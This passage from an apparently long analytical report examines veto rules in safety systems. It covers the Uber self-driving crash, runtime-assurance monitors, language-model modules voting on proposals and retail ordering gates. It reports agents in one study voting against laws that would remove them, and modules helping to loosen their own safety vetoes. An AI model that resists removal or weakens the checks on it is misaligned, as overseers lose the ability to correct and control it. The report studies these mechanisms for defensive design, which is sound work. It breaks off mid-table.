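| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle, not in the car's path | Radar detected her |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Unknown object, not moving | No response |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle, not moving | No response |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternated between vehicle and unknown object | No response |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle, not moving | No response |
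| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle, travelling along the next lane | No response |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Unknown object, partly in the car's path | System planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle, fully in the car's path | Emergency recognised, braking suppressed |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle, fully in the car's path | Suppression ended, alert sounded, gradual slowdown planned |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | | Operator took the steering wheel |

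The car slowed slightly before the alert because it was approaching a right turn on its planned route, not because of Herzberg.

The system predicted an object's path partly from its earlier positions, but it stopped using those positions whenever it reclassified the object. Each time it switched between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object, it therefore treated Herzberg as a new, stationary object. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and according to the NTSB, its design didn't account for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

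These errors used up most of the available time. According to the recorded speeds and positions, the car was more than 100 metres away when the radar first detected her. Gentle braking at 2 metres per second squared (m/s²) would have stopped it in 98 metres.

### The rules for emergency braking

Uber limited the automated system's deceleration to 7 m/s² and the rate at which it could change to 5 m/s² per second, so the system needed 1.4 seconds to go from no braking to the maximum. The system treated a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision would require exceeding either limit.

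In an emergency, the system suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard and calculated another path. The operator could take over during that second. Uber told the NTSB that it introduced the delay because false alarms could cause extreme and unnecessary manoeuvres. The car didn't alert the operator when the delay began.

If the danger remained after one second, the car braked as hard as the limits allowed, but only if that could still prevent the collision. If braking couldn't prevent it, the car sounded an alert and began to slow down gradually. Uber had not designed it to brake hard merely to make a collision less severe.

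The NTSB found that this last rule increased the risk of testing on public roads. Its report doesn't describe the design as a vote or calculate a veto threshold, but we can describe it in those terms if we treat the hazard detector as a voting member responsible for safety and the planned path as a proposal. The detector's vote against the path then led to hard braking only if it lasted a full second and braking within the limits could still prevent the crash. The second condition kept the detector from triggering hard braking when it was too late to avoid a collision but not too late to reduce the harm.

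Removing the one-second delay alone would probably not have prevented this crash. When the delay began, the car could no longer avoid a collision within Uber's braking limits. Without the delay, the alert and gradual slowdown would have come a second earlier, but the system still would not have braked hard. Even if Uber had allowed hard braking within those limits to reduce the impact, the car would have been travelling at more than 30 mph when it reached Herzberg, according to a rough calculation from the recorded speeds.

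The threshold also can't be converted directly into a ratio of the harms from each kind of error under the previous section's blocking rule, because Uber defined an emergency by the braking required, not by the probability of a collision. A needless emergency stop risks a collision from behind. Uber's records list 37 crashes and incidents involving its test vehicles in autonomous mode between September 2016 and March 2018, and in 25 of them another vehicle hit the test car from behind. The NTSB does not attribute these to false alarms. But at 43 mph, a car that waits a second before braking travels another 19 metres towards the hazard.

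### The disabled Volvo system

The Volvo had its own automatic emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians, but it switched off whenever Uber's computer was driving. Volvo and Uber told the NTSB this was because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could interfere with each other, and because Volvo had not designed the brake module to prioritise between the systems' commands. The car therefore had two systems that could call for braking but no rule for combining their commands. Uber solved this by disabling one of them, much as DAMN's mode manager could set a behaviour's weight to zero.

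Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in Herzberg's movement. Volvo's system would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and started braking 1.4 seconds before. If the driver did nothing, the simulated car avoided her in 17 variations and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Slowing the car helped partly because it gave her time to walk out of its path.

These results come from the manufacturer and assume the sensors worked perfectly. The pedestrian function was designed for speeds of up to 43 mph, and the Uber car was travelling at or just above that speed. Even so, the NTSB found that Uber had removed a layer of protection by disabling the Volvo system without fully replacing its functions.

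### The operator and the company

The operator was supposed to be the main safeguard in an emergency. In effect, she had a veto over everything the computer did, but she could use it only if she was watching the road. According to phone records, her phone was streaming a television show. She looked down towards the centre console for 34% of the 31.5 minutes that the car was moving on public roads. She looked down again 6 seconds before impact and up about 1 second before it.

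The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause of the crash. It found that an attentive operator would probably have had enough time to avoid Herzberg or reduce the force of the impact. It also found that Uber had contributed through inadequate risk assessment, poor oversight of operators and a failure to guard against automation complacency, the tendency to stop paying attention to a system that usually works. The NTSB attributed all three problems to an inadequate safety culture. It listed Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk and Arizona's insufficient oversight of automated vehicle testing as further contributing factors.

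Fortune (2019) reports that, less than five months before the crash, Uber had gone from two operators per car to one, and that its self-driving unit had no formal safety plan. The NTSB found that the staffing change gave the remaining operator more to do and removed a person who might have noticed the danger. Uber had cameras that could show whether operators were paying attention, but it rarely reviewed the recordings.

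After the crash, Uber brought back the second operator and began monitoring operators' attention in real time. It also made Volvo's emergency braking available while its own system was driving, began keeping the tracking history of reclassified objects, and allowed maximum braking to reduce the severity of a crash. Uber told the NTSB that its new software would have started braking for Herzberg more than 4 seconds before the impact. That is the company's own estimate, but it fits the timeline, in which most of the delay came from the old software misreading her path.

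### Runtime assurance

An alternative, called *runtime assurance*, is to intervene while a safe response is still possible, even if a collision is far from certain. Its best-known form, the Simplex architecture, pairs a capable but unverified controller with a simpler one that engineers have verified to be safe. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes a version in which the capable controller is a learned model. A monitor checks the running system, and a switch transfers control to the simple controller when the system approaches a safety boundary. This is useful because engineers cannot yet fully verify realistic learned systems.

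The monitor can veto the capable controller, and the simple controller provides the default outcome. The switch must happen while the simple controller can still keep the system safe. A car travelling at 43 mph needs about 27 metres to stop if it brakes at 7 m/s² from the start. A backup controller that can only brake must therefore take over while the obstacle is still more than 27 metres away, with some extra room for the brakes to respond.

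The safety margin causes needless takeovers. If engineers can guarantee braking of only 5 m/s² because the road might be wet, the backup must take over at 37 metres. On a dry road, the extra 10 metres are unnecessary, and the backup could brake needlessly for a cyclist who was about to leave the lane. The only way to avoid such a false block is to know more about the road or the cyclist.

The same problem arises in more complex systems, where engineers must estimate the set of states from which the safe controller can recover. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) explains that a fixed approximation of this set makes the check quick to compute but often overly cautious. If the approximation leaves out recoverable states, the safe controller takes over in them unnecessarily. Better information about the system's surroundings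 can reduce these takeovers. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026) cites earlier work showing that better inference allows safety filters to be less conservative.

Runtime assurance might not have saved Herzberg if its monitor had relied on Uber's path predictions. Uber's system first placed her partly in the car's path 1.5 seconds before impact, when the car was roughly 26 to 28 metres away. Braking at 7 m/s², the car needed about that distance to stop, even if the brakes responded instantly. To act earlier, the monitor would have had to treat an unknown object in the next lane as one that might move into the car's path. On a busy road, the same rule could trigger braking for many objects that never do.

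*Certifiable State Integrity Should Be Built from Local Validity, Not Global Scale* (2026) warns that separating the two controllers does not by itself make them independent. Engineers also have to examine shared sensors, processors and power supplies, and show that the monitor detects hazards early enough. The paper proposes comparing control methods on a car that drives from dry asphalt onto a slippery patch, with false interventions among the main outcomes. Measured rates of needless takeovers in ordinary driving are hard to find, so the extent of this problem remains uncertain.

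A command that avoids a collision may leave a car unable to finish its trip. The *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) therefore checks whether a command would let the car reach its checkpoints, avoid restricted areas and stay within its remaining budget.

*Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) applies a similar idea to AI agents that propose changes to cloud computing systems. A gate blocks each proposed change until it passes an approval procedure. The gate can enforce the procedure strictly, but the judgement that a change is safe is still probabilistic and depends on how well the developers have calibrated it.

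## Six language-model modules that could each block a proposal

A language model can explain why it is vetoing a proposal, so designers can require it to name a specific defect before its objection counts. *Self-Evolving Coordination Protocol in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (de la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz, 2026), a paper from the Spanish bank Grupo Santander, compares rules with and without this requirement. Six language-model modules judged the same six proposals under four voting rules.

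Each proposal was a design for a Byzantine consensus protocol, which lets a network of computers agree on a result even if some of them fail or send false messages. A design had to work whenever fewer than a third of the computers were faulty, and the number of messages could grow no faster than the square of the number of computers. Each design also needed complete proofs and an explanation of at most 500 words. In the experiment, all six designs were assumed to meet these requirements.

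Three modules ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and specialised in novelty, correct proofs and simplicity. The other three ran on GPT-4 and specialised in resistance to attack, proof methods and running costs. Every module answered a fixed questionnaire about each proposal, and its answers produced a score from 0 to 1. Each module also recommended acceptance or a veto and listed any technical objections.

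| Rule | How one module can stop a proposal | Accepted, out of six |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimity | By vetoing it | 0 |
| Average score of at least 0.6 | It can't if the others score the proposal highly enough | 6 |
| Rule designed by the modules | Through high regret or an unresolved objection | 2 |
| Revised version of that rule | The same, with different limits | 3 |

### Deadlock under unanimity

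Every proposal drew at least one veto. Modules specializing in proofs objected to designs built for efficiency, and those focused on efficiency objected to designs built around clear proofs. Modules also objected to the complexity of designs with new mechanisms.

If each module had independently vetoed 10% of acceptable proposals, the group would have rejected all six proposals only about 1% of the time. For the group to reject all six half the time, each module would have to veto about 31% of acceptable proposals. But the researchers had picked proposals that would provoke disagreement, so we can't use the result to estimate how often specialised modules would deadlock in ordinary use.

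Language-model agents can also fail to agree when their preferences don't conflict. *Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026) reports an experiment in which groups of 4, 8 or 16 agents tried to settle on a number, with no reason to prefer any particular one. Only 41.6% of 600 runs ended in valid agreement, and most of the failed runs ran out of time. The success rate fell from 46.6% in groups of four to 33.3% in groups of sixteen. Both models tested were small, and the larger one succeeded far more often (67.4% against 15.8%), so stronger models might do better.

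*Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (2026) reports that fixed filtering algorithms restored agreement in a similar game when every agent could communicate with every other. These filters discard extreme values before combining the rest. This works well for choosing an arbitrary number, but it would also discard a safety module's lone objection as an extreme value.

### Acceptance under the average

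The average gave each module a weight of 1/6, so a zero from one module is certain to block a proposal only if the threshold exceeds 5/6, or about 0.83. At a threshold of 0.6, a proposal with one zero still passes if the other five scores average at least 0.72, and a proposal with two zeros passes if the other four average at least 0.9. Raising the threshold to 0.85 would give every module a veto, but it would also reject a proposal that all six scored at 0.8.

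The averaging rule used the modules' scores, while the unanimity rule used their accept-or-veto recommendations. The researchers don't report the scores or how low a score had to be for a module to veto a proposal. A proposal that every module scores at 0.7 passes under averaging, but it fails under unanimity if one module vetoes at that score. Some of the gap between zero and six acceptances may therefore come from strict veto thresholds within the modules.

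### The rule the modules designed

After the deadlock, the researchers asked the modules to design a rule that would accept more proposals than unanimity and finish within a fixed time. The rule could not simply compare one combined score with a threshold. The modules produced a rule with five parts:

1. Remove any proposal that another one beats outright, by scoring at least as high with every module and higher with at least one.
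2. Reject any proposal that causes a module too much regret. A module's regret is the highest score it gave any proposal minus the score it gave this one.
3. Require a minimum number of modules to score the proposal above a set level. These requirements relax from one round to the next.
4. Accept a proposal only if no valid objection remains. A valid objection names a specific, checkable defect, and it stands until the module withdraws it or acknowledges a documented rebuttal.
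5. Reject any proposal that hasn't passed by the final round.

The cap on regret gives each module a limited veto, which depends on how the module scores the other proposals. Suppose the cap is 0.3. A module that gives its favourite proposal 0.9 blocks everything it scores below 0.6. But if a safety module scores every proposal at 0.1 because it considers them all dangerous, its regret is zero for each one, and the cap doesn't let it block any of them. To block them all, it would need a fixed minimum score or a valid objection.

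The support requirement relaxes from round to round, but the researchers define each module's scores as fixed, so any proposal with enough support in an early round also has enough in the final one. The extra rounds matter mainly because they give modules time to resolve objections.

### Objections that others can check

Under the objection requirement, a single module can still block a proposal. The objecting module decides whether a rebuttal is good enough, and because the default outcome is rejection, it can also block the proposal by maintaining its objection until the rounds run out. But it can no longer block a proposal merely because it would prefer a simpler one. It has to identify a problem, such as a proof that ignores messages arriving out of order.

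This rule works better for errors in a proof than for estimates of risk. A module might estimate a 2% chance of serious failure because a design resembles others that failed, without being able to identify a faulty step. If a missed harm is 1,000 times as bad as a false block, blocking is justified once the risk exceeds about 0.1%, and 2% is about twenty times that. Under the rule, the module's objection still wouldn't count.

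A checkable objection can also be wrong, since language models sometimes invent defects that sound specific. The rule doesn't require anyone outside the dispute to check the objection. Some other designs require a reviewer to prove its objection before the objection has any force.

The opposite error is to withdraw a correct objection under pressure from the group. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) classifies 2,677 records of faulty group decisions and finds premature consensus in 1,913 of them. In 153 records, the agents appeared to agree but had never resolved a real conflict. These counts cover only faulty decisions, so they don't show how common the problem is overall.

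Whether models decide better by voting independently or by reaching consensus seems to depend on their size. *L-MAD* (2026) compares ways of reaching a decision after models debate legal questions. Models with about 8 billion parameters did better when they voted independently, because having to reach consensus often led them to adopt the dominant argument uncritically. Models with 30 billion or more generally did better with consensus. A system that relies on a small safety model should therefore record that model's verdict before the discussion starts, and treat a later withdrawal of its objection as weak evidence that the danger is gone.

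### The revision

The designed rule accepted two proposals. The researchers list possible reasons for the four rejections but don't match them to individual proposals, so it is unclear how often an objection was decisive.

The modules then suggested changes to the rule's numbers, including the regret cap and the support requirements. A revision needed approval from at least four of the six modules and had to pass external checks. The researchers also required a written explanation and kept the old version so they could restore it. Five modules approved the revision, which accepted the same two proposals and one more. The researchers don't report the old numbers, the new ones, or which module voted against the change.

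De la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz describe the increase from two to three as a 50% improvement, but it amounts to one proposal. They ran each rule only once, and the same models might have produced different scores on another run. They therefore present their results as evidence that these outcomes can occur and make no claim about how often. The modules had also seen how the earlier rules treated these six proposals before they wrote and revised their own rules, so new proposals would have been a fairer test.

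A larger problem is that the study counts acceptances without measuring whether they were correct. A rule that accepted every proposal unread would also have scored six. Since the experiment assumed that all six proposals met the hard requirements, it contained no known harmful proposal for a veto to stop. It can therefore show how many proposals the vetoes rejected, but not what they would have prevented.

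Even the harm done by the vetoes is uncertain, because some of them may have been right. The researchers report that they verified the hard requirements separately from the modules' judgments, but they list using formal proof assistants for this as future work. If one of the proofs contained a gap, the proof specialists' objections were correct, and accepting the proof based on the average was a mistake.

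### Should members help loosen their own vetoes?

Letting modules suggest changes makes sense because repeated deadlock may mean that veto thresholds are too strict, and the modules' objections can help identify which ones. But the Santander modules had instructions to increase acceptances and no examples of harmful proposals that the rule had stopped, so they could learn only that the rule was too strict.

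Any four of the six modules could also vote to raise the regret cap, even if a module that relied on it for protection objected. Scores run from 0 to 1, so a cap of 1 would never block a proposal. The external checks covered matters such as screening, record-keeping and a guaranteed end to the process, and none of the listed conditions would clearly have ruled out such a cap.

Barbera and Jackson (2000), in *Choosing How to Choose*, call a strict rule "inherently unstable" if a weaker majority can amend it. Their example is California, where school bonds needed a two-thirds majority but a simple majority could change that requirement. In 2000, 53.4% of voters approved a proposition that lowered the requirement to 55%.

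One solution is to require the consent of the members that the rule protects. Under a draft constitution for the European Union, ministers could move from unanimity to a qualified majority in a given area only if national leaders agreed unanimously. Barbera and Jackson prove that, in their model, a group that uses majority rule for ordinary decisions and unanimity for changes to that rule will never vote to change it. But a stable rule can still be a bad one, because a faulty safety module that blocks every proposal can also block its own repair if any change requires its consent.

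Letting the ordinary voting rule decide its own replacement carries a different risk. In *Centralization and Stability in Formal Constitutions*, Gafni (2025) models members who want to get their preferred outcome in as many votes as possible. If five members decide by majority and each is independently as likely to favour a proposal as to oppose it, each gets its preferred outcome about 69% of the time. Three of them can raise their own rate to 75% by voting to exclude the other two. Under these assumptions, and if indifferent members may vote either way, Gafni proves that dictatorship is the only rule that can never be voted out.

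A module built to check proofs may not have winning votes as a goal, so this result doesn't predict how AI systems will behave. Gafni also warns that, even without that goal, ordinary decisions about budgets, appointments and emergencies can leave a higher-level rule with no effect. In an AI system, an ordinary vote to rewrite the safety module's instructions or replace its model could likewise leave the module with a formal veto that it might never use.

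Some language models vote differently when a rule affects them. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) had groups of five agents manage a simulated fishery by writing and voting on laws in computer code. Some laws removed a member from the group. In seven of the eight models tested, agents were less likely to vote for their own law if it would remove them than if it would remove someone else. Qwen 3.5 122B agents voted for their own law 3% of the time when it would remove them and 85% of the time when it would remove someone else.

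The form of the ballot also affected approval. In Rehm's controlled test, the same removal law won approval 8% of the time when a preview named the member it would remove, and 55% when the removal would come later. Showing voters the full code didn't close the gap. A higher regret cap would appear on a ballot as a small change to a number, with no mention of whose objections it would override. Developers could attach a list of past decisions that the change would have reversed. But losing some blocking power is much milder than removal, so these approval rates may not carry over.

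Rules set by an outsider can also fail when conditions change. *Internal vs. External* (Niranjani, Kumar and Tan, 2026) compared rules that six agents adopted by majority vote with rules that an automated search found in advance. In the search, cooperation improved when agents gave up a little of their own payoff to punish those who contributed too little. The voting agents never proposed this in 30 runs, although some proposed a 5% penalty for low contributions. The search's rules worked better in the two games that rewarded cooperation. When the researchers changed one game so that cooperation destroyed value, those rules became the worst option, while the agents adapted their own.

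Niranjani and colleagues suggest starting with outside rules and letting members amend them. A safety veto would be safer if members could only propose amendments and someone outside the group had to approve them. De la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz similarly recommend that real financial systems have fixed legal and risk limits and require human approval for significant changes to the voting rule.

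Whoever approves a looser rule should first test it on proposals with known flaws. The Santander experiment had no such proposals. The test set would have to be fairly large, because a rule that blocked all 30 flawed proposals in a test could still miss nearly 10% of flawed proposals in use, at 95% confidence.

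## Three safety gates whose verdicts are combined

In the Santander experiment, each proposal stayed the same while the modules judged it. But some safety modules can also change a proposal, for instance by replacing an out-of-date price, and then the other modules' approvals may no longer apply. Besanson (2026), in *One Gate Is Not Enough*, works through this problem for a software agent that orders stock for a retailer. Each order has to pass three automatic checks, or gates:

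- The permission gate checks whether the agent has the authority to place an order of this value.
- The budget gate forecasts the order's cost and carbon emissions and compares them with the remaining budget.
- The evidence gate checks the records behind the order, such as the age of a price.

Besanson introduced the gates separately earlier the same year, in *SARC* (2026), *Green SARC* (2026) and *SARC-DQ* (2026). The later paper combines the gates' software without changing it and tests the combination on simulated orders, using real retail data with artificial defects. The tests don't use a language model, so they show how the rules interact but not how an AI agent would respond to them.

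### The strictest verdict wins

Each gate returns one of five verdicts, listed here from most permissive to strictest. Only the weighted rules discussed below use the scores.

| Verdict | What happens to the order | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Admit | It goes ahead unchanged | 1 |
| Substitute | It goes ahead with a defective value replaced | 0.75 |
| Degrade | It goes ahead in a restricted form | 0.5 |
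| Escalate | It waits for a person to decide | 0.25 |
| Block | It doesn't go ahead | 0 |

The strictest of the three verdicts applies. If the permission gate admits an order, the budget gate degrades it, and the evidence gate escalates it, the combined verdict is escalate and the order waits for a person. Besanson calls an order *held* if its combined verdict is escalate or block. Each gate can hold an order regardless of the other two verdicts, so each has a veto.

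As long as no gate changes the order, it doesn't matter which gate runs first, and adding a gate can never make the system more permissive. Besanson confirmed this by computer for every sequence of up to four verdicts.

Access-control software has long used a version of this rule called "deny overrides", and several recent systems for AI agents do the same. In the framework that *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes, nothing can override a single denial. *VeriWeave Govern* (2026) ranks denial above review and review above approval, and sends any action that matches no rule to review. *Tether* (2026) also puts denial first, but each policy sets its own default for unmatched actions. If that default is to allow, an action that matches no rule goes ahead even though no gate has judged it safe.

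Strict rules also need a way to handle exceptions. *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (2026) gives the example of an organisation that bans exports of regulated data but lets an agent export it if the agent has a credential from a named compliance authority. A declared priority ranks this permission above the ban. Under the strictest-verdict rule, the ban would win unless its author had written the exception into it. Priorities make exceptions easier to add, but a badly chosen priority could remove a veto.

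Holding orders can be expensive. In a simulated run with tight budgets, the gates held 6,747 of 10,164 orders. The held orders would have been worth about 656,000 in total, compared with 104,000 for those that went ahead. Besanson doesn't estimate what the retailer would lose by going without the stock, so we can't tell from the results whether the thresholds strike the right balance between missed harm and false blocks.

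### When a weighted score lets a blocked order through

A developer could instead give each gate a weight, add up the weighted scores and admit any order that reaches a threshold. Let W be the total weight and w the weight of the lightest gate. A weighted score can let a blocked order through exactly when

threshold ≤ W − w.

Every gate has a veto only if the threshold is above W − w, which follows from applying the veto test from the start of the report to the lightest gate.

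An earlier draft of Besanson's paper made the stronger claim that vetoes must fail under any rule whose total rises with each gate's score, provided the rule can admit at least one order. An automated review that Besanson commissioned found a counterexample in which three gates each have a weight of 1 and the threshold is 2.5. Three full approvals total 3 and pass, but if any gate blocks the order, the total is at most 2 and the order is rejected. Besanson withdrew the claim and replaced it with the condition above.

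This threshold of 2.5 also stops orders that no gate holds. If one gate admits an order, another substitutes a value and the third degrades the order, the total is only 2.25. The threshold rejects 17 of the 27 combinations of verdicts in which no gate holds the order.

With these scores, no choice of weights can reproduce the strictest-verdict rule. If all three gates degrade an order, it should go ahead, and it scores half of W. If the lightest gate escalates an order and the other two admit it, the order should wait, but it scores at least three quarters of W. Any threshold low enough to let the first order through also lets the second through. A weighted sum would work if every verdict that lets an order go ahead scored 1, the other two verdicts scored 0 and the threshold were W, but that is equivalent to the veto rule.

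The condition covers only blocks, because an escalation still scores 0.25. With three weights of 1 and a threshold of 2.1, an order that any gate blocks cannot pass, but an order with one escalation and two approvals scores 2.25 and goes ahead without waiting for anyone to review it.

Besanson tested 66 sets of weights at four thresholds each, for 264 combinations. Three gates with five possible verdicts each can produce 125 sets of verdicts, and in 98 of these at least one gate holds the order. The most permissive combination admitted 48 of the 98, while the strictest-verdict rule admitted none.

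Giving the budget gate all the weight and setting the threshold at 0.5 produces this figure of 48. This is a case of domination, because the other two gates cannot affect the result. Equal weights that add up to 1 do almost as badly with the same threshold, since a direct count gives 45 of the 98. These figures count possible sets of verdicts, and some sets may be much more common than others in practice.

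Spending also shows the difference between a hard limit and a trade-off. In *Green SARC*, Besanson simulated an agent that was penalized for spending, with the penalty tuned so that the agent would meet its budget on average. The agent overspent in 91.5% of runs, while a budget gate prevented overspending in all of them. But the gate depends on its forecasts. On records of real chatbot conversations, a safety margin intended to cover 95% of costs covered only 92%. A margin based on the sizes of past forecasting errors covered 95.2%.

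### An approval that no longer applies

The strictest-verdict rule works only if the gates evaluate the order that the agent will place. When the evidence gate replaces a defective price, the agent may change the quantity it orders, which changes the order's total value. The permission gate's limit applies to that value, and the budget gate's forecast depends on it.

Suppose the agent reads an out-of-date unit cost of $5 and plans to buy 20 units for $100. The permission gate has a limit of $110, so it approves the order. The evidence gate then corrects the unit cost to $8, and the agent reduces the order to 15 units, which cost $120. If the system runs each gate only once, using the original figures, the agent places an order above its limit because the permission gate checked only the $100 version.

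The same thing happened in Besanson's simulation, where a correction to one order raised the value from 31.06 to 40.02, past a limit of 35.54. The system placed the order when it checked the gates only once, but escalated it when it checked them again after the correction.

In a run of 10,164 orders, single checks let through 239 that broke a limit. The run shows that this failure can occur but not how often it would in practice, because Besanson deliberately set the limits between the original and corrected values.

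The error can also cause a false block. If the recorded price is too high, the permission gate may hold an order whose corrected value is within the limit. Besanson shows that this is possible, but it didn't occur in the simulation, which used limits designed to produce false approvals.

### Checking the final order again

The remedy is to make any repairs first, recalculate everything that depends on them, and then run all three gates on the final order. The strictest of these new verdicts applies. The evidence gate runs again too, because it needs to check the replacement value. Besanson proves that no order that breaks a gate's rules can go ahead under this procedure, given seven assumptions:

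1. Each gate always gives the same verdict on the same inputs.
2. The number of repairs is limited.
3. Applying the evidence repair twice has the same effect as applying it once.
4. The replacement value passes the evidence gate's checks.
5. The system recalculates every figure that depends on a repaired value.
6. Every relevant gate checks the final order.
7. Nothing relevant changes between the final check and the purchase.

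Across 30 simulated runs, the procedure let through no order that broke a gate's rules, and it held no clean order that was authorised and within budget. But the audit applied the same rules as the gates, so these results mainly confirm that the software works as Besanson designed it. A language model acting as a gate could break the first assumption by approving an order and later rejecting the same one. Besanson claims only that the proof holds for the implemented setting, and notes that four rounds of automated review do not replace human peer review.

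Developers may not need to re-run every gate after a repair if they know which inputs the repair can change. Repairing a supplier's address, for example, may affect the permission gate but not the budget gate. Besanson recommends re-running all the gates when developers don't fully know which gates a repair affects, or when that may change.

The seventh assumption is hard to guarantee outside a simulation. A price can change or another agent can spend part of the same budget just after the final check. *Approved Too Late* (2026) studies this problem in systems that adjust themselves as they run, where a language model may approve an action that is no longer appropriate by the time the system carries it out.

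*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026) documents similar failures in real products. It examines 17 published security advisories in which software had effects beyond what someone had approved. In five of them, the approval remained in force after a script, configuration or policy changed. In the other twelve, nothing had changed, but the product did more than the approval covered. Re-running the gates would help with the first five only if the gates checked whatever had changed, and with the other twelve only if they checked the full action the software was about to take.

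Cancelling an approval whenever anything changes is safer but can block safe actions. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent approved to put a saved copy of data into use. An audit update and a failed validation test both change the copy's version number, but only the failed test makes the copy unsafe to use. A system that checks only the version number would stop the agent in both cases. Checking whether the copy is still eligible when the agent acts would stop it only after the failed test.

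### The order of repairs

In a second simulated workflow, the agent places weekly orders, and the budget gate can make repairs as well. If an order is over budget, the gate reduces the quantity until the predicted cost and carbon emissions fit. Besanson found that the result can depend on whether this happens before or after the evidence gate corrects the price.

In one case, the agent wants 10 units at a recorded cost of 5 each. The true cost is 10 each, and the cost budget is 60. If the evidence gate corrects the unit cost first, the order's total rises to 100, and the budget gate then cuts it to 5 units costing 50. (A budget of 60 would allow 6 units, so the carbon limit presumably removes the sixth.) If the budget gate acts first, the order appears to cost 50 and is not reduced. The evidence gate then corrects the unit cost, and the order's total becomes 100.

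Besanson tried both sequences at 243 grid points, which combined three values each of quantity, recorded cost, true cost, cost budget and carbon budget. The results differed at 86 points, or about 35%. They differed at 150 of 200 points chosen randomly within the same ranges. Neither figure is an estimate of how often the sequence would matter for a real retailer, since real orders may not be spread evenly across these ranges.

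Checking the final order again would catch the overspending in this example, but the system would then hold an order for 10 units that it can't afford. Correcting the price first would have produced an affordable order for 5, and no hold would have been needed.

Besanson therefore recommends making the sequence of repairs part of the safety policy, with a written specification and a record of changes. For these two gates, the price correction should come first, because the budget calculation uses the price. Besanson's proof doesn't cover three or more kinds of repair. In that case there may be no such simple sequence, because a later repair can create a need for an earlier one, and the system could keep repairing the same order indefinitely.

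### Harms that no gate detects

Combining gates adds no protection against a problem that none of them can detect. In a simulated run of 10,164 orders, Besanson inserted 1,525 defects of eight kinds. The gates repaired 439 of the defective orders and held 572. The other 514 had missing source information or unusual but plausible values, which no gate caught. All three gates admitted these orders unchanged, so the strictest verdict was still "admit".

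Three approvals can look more reassuring than they are, because the permission and budget gates both use the recorded price without checking it. If the evidence gate misses an error in that price, the other two approvals don't make the price any more likely to be right.

Using a more capable model for the agent may not help either. In *SARC-DQ*, Besanson asked four Claude models to place orders with defective prices. The cheapest model placed materially wrong orders in 60% of cases, and the most expensive in 62%. The models couldn't see most of the warning signs, which were in metadata such as the date or source of a price.

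The evidence gate, which could read the metadata, caught every out-of-date price in the test but none of the prices whose units had silently changed, as might happen if a price per box replaced a price per item. These unit errors accounted for 83% of the losses that better data could have prevented, so the gate did not measurably reduce the total loss. When Besanson degraded the metadata, the gate's detection rate for the kinds of defect it covered fell from 83% to 67%.

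Besanson acknowledges in *SARC* that hard checks stop harmful actions only if the developers have defined those actions correctly. If they haven't, an audit can confirm that the system followed its rules while the harm continues.

### Contaminated replacement values

The evidence gate takes its replacement values from a store of prices it has already admitted. If a wrong price passes all of the gate's checks, it enters the store, and the gate may later use it to "correct" another record.

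Suppose an item costs $8, but a faulty record gives $12. The evidence gate doesn't flag $12 as implausible, so it admits the record and stores the price. If the next record is out of date, the gate replaces its price with the stored $12. Running the gates again doesn't reveal the mistake, because $12 passes the same checks as before. The fourth assumption in Besanson's proof requires a replacement value to pass the evidence gate's checks, but not to be true.

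Besanson tested two ways to reduce this contamination. One trusts a new price only after the gate has admitted three consistent readings in a row. The other uses the median of the last three prices. The following table shows the average number of contaminated replacements per run, over 30 runs of each workflow:

| Workflow | Store admitted prices immediately | Wait for three consistent readings | Use the median of three |
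|---|---|---|---|
| Daily orders | 14.70 | 0.20 | 1.83 |
| Weekly orders | 1.83 | 0.07 | 0.13 |

Both methods reduced contamination in every run with daily orders. Average contamination also fell with weekly orders, but the experiment failed its preregistered test, which required a reduction in every run. Some weekly runs had no contaminated replacements to begin with, so no reduction was possible in those runs.

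Neither method is reliable if the same error recurs. Three records with the same wrong price would satisfy the waiting rule, and two would set the median. Waiting for consistent readings also delays the gate's response to genuine price changes. If the item's price rises from $8 to $12, the gate could keep replacing defective prices with $8 until it has seen the new price three times.

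## A reviewer that may block, replace or only correct with proof

Besanson's evidence gate could hold an order or change its price. A reviewer that only blocks another member's proposal leaves the default outcome in place, whereas replacing the proposal lets it choose what the system does instead. Montesquieu made the same distinction for governments in Book XI of *The Spirit of the Laws* (1748), where he separates the power to annul a decision from the power to make or amend one. He thought a king should be able to reject laws to protect his own office, but not to write them.

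### Blocking, replacing and sending back

If the delivery robot's safety module wrongly blocks a route, the robot stands still and the parcel arrives late. If the module can also choose a new route, the same mistake could send the robot down a more dangerous one that no other module has approved. Unless the designer limits the actions that the reviewer can choose, a wrong replacement can do much more damage than a wrong block, which can do no more than the default outcome does.

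*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) compares three ways a safety layer can limit software that learns by trial and error. The layer can replace an unverified action with a safe one, move it to the nearest safe action, or offer the learner only safe actions. All three methods require a model that covers everything relevant to safety. With such a model, the check never passes an unsafe action, though it may reject safe ones. In simulated tests with a pendulum and a small drone, all three methods stayed safe, and replacing unverified actions performed best on average.

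A reviewer can also send a proposal back for revision. *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (Tanveer, 2026) tested this on 100 olympiad mathematics problems. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite answered each problem, and a reviewer accepted or rejected the answer. After a rejection, Gemini read the reviewer's critique and answered once more.

| Reviewer | Correct answers rejected (of 52) | Wrong answers rejected (of 48) | Wrong answers fixed | Correct answers spoiled | Final accuracy |
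|---|---|---|---|---|---|
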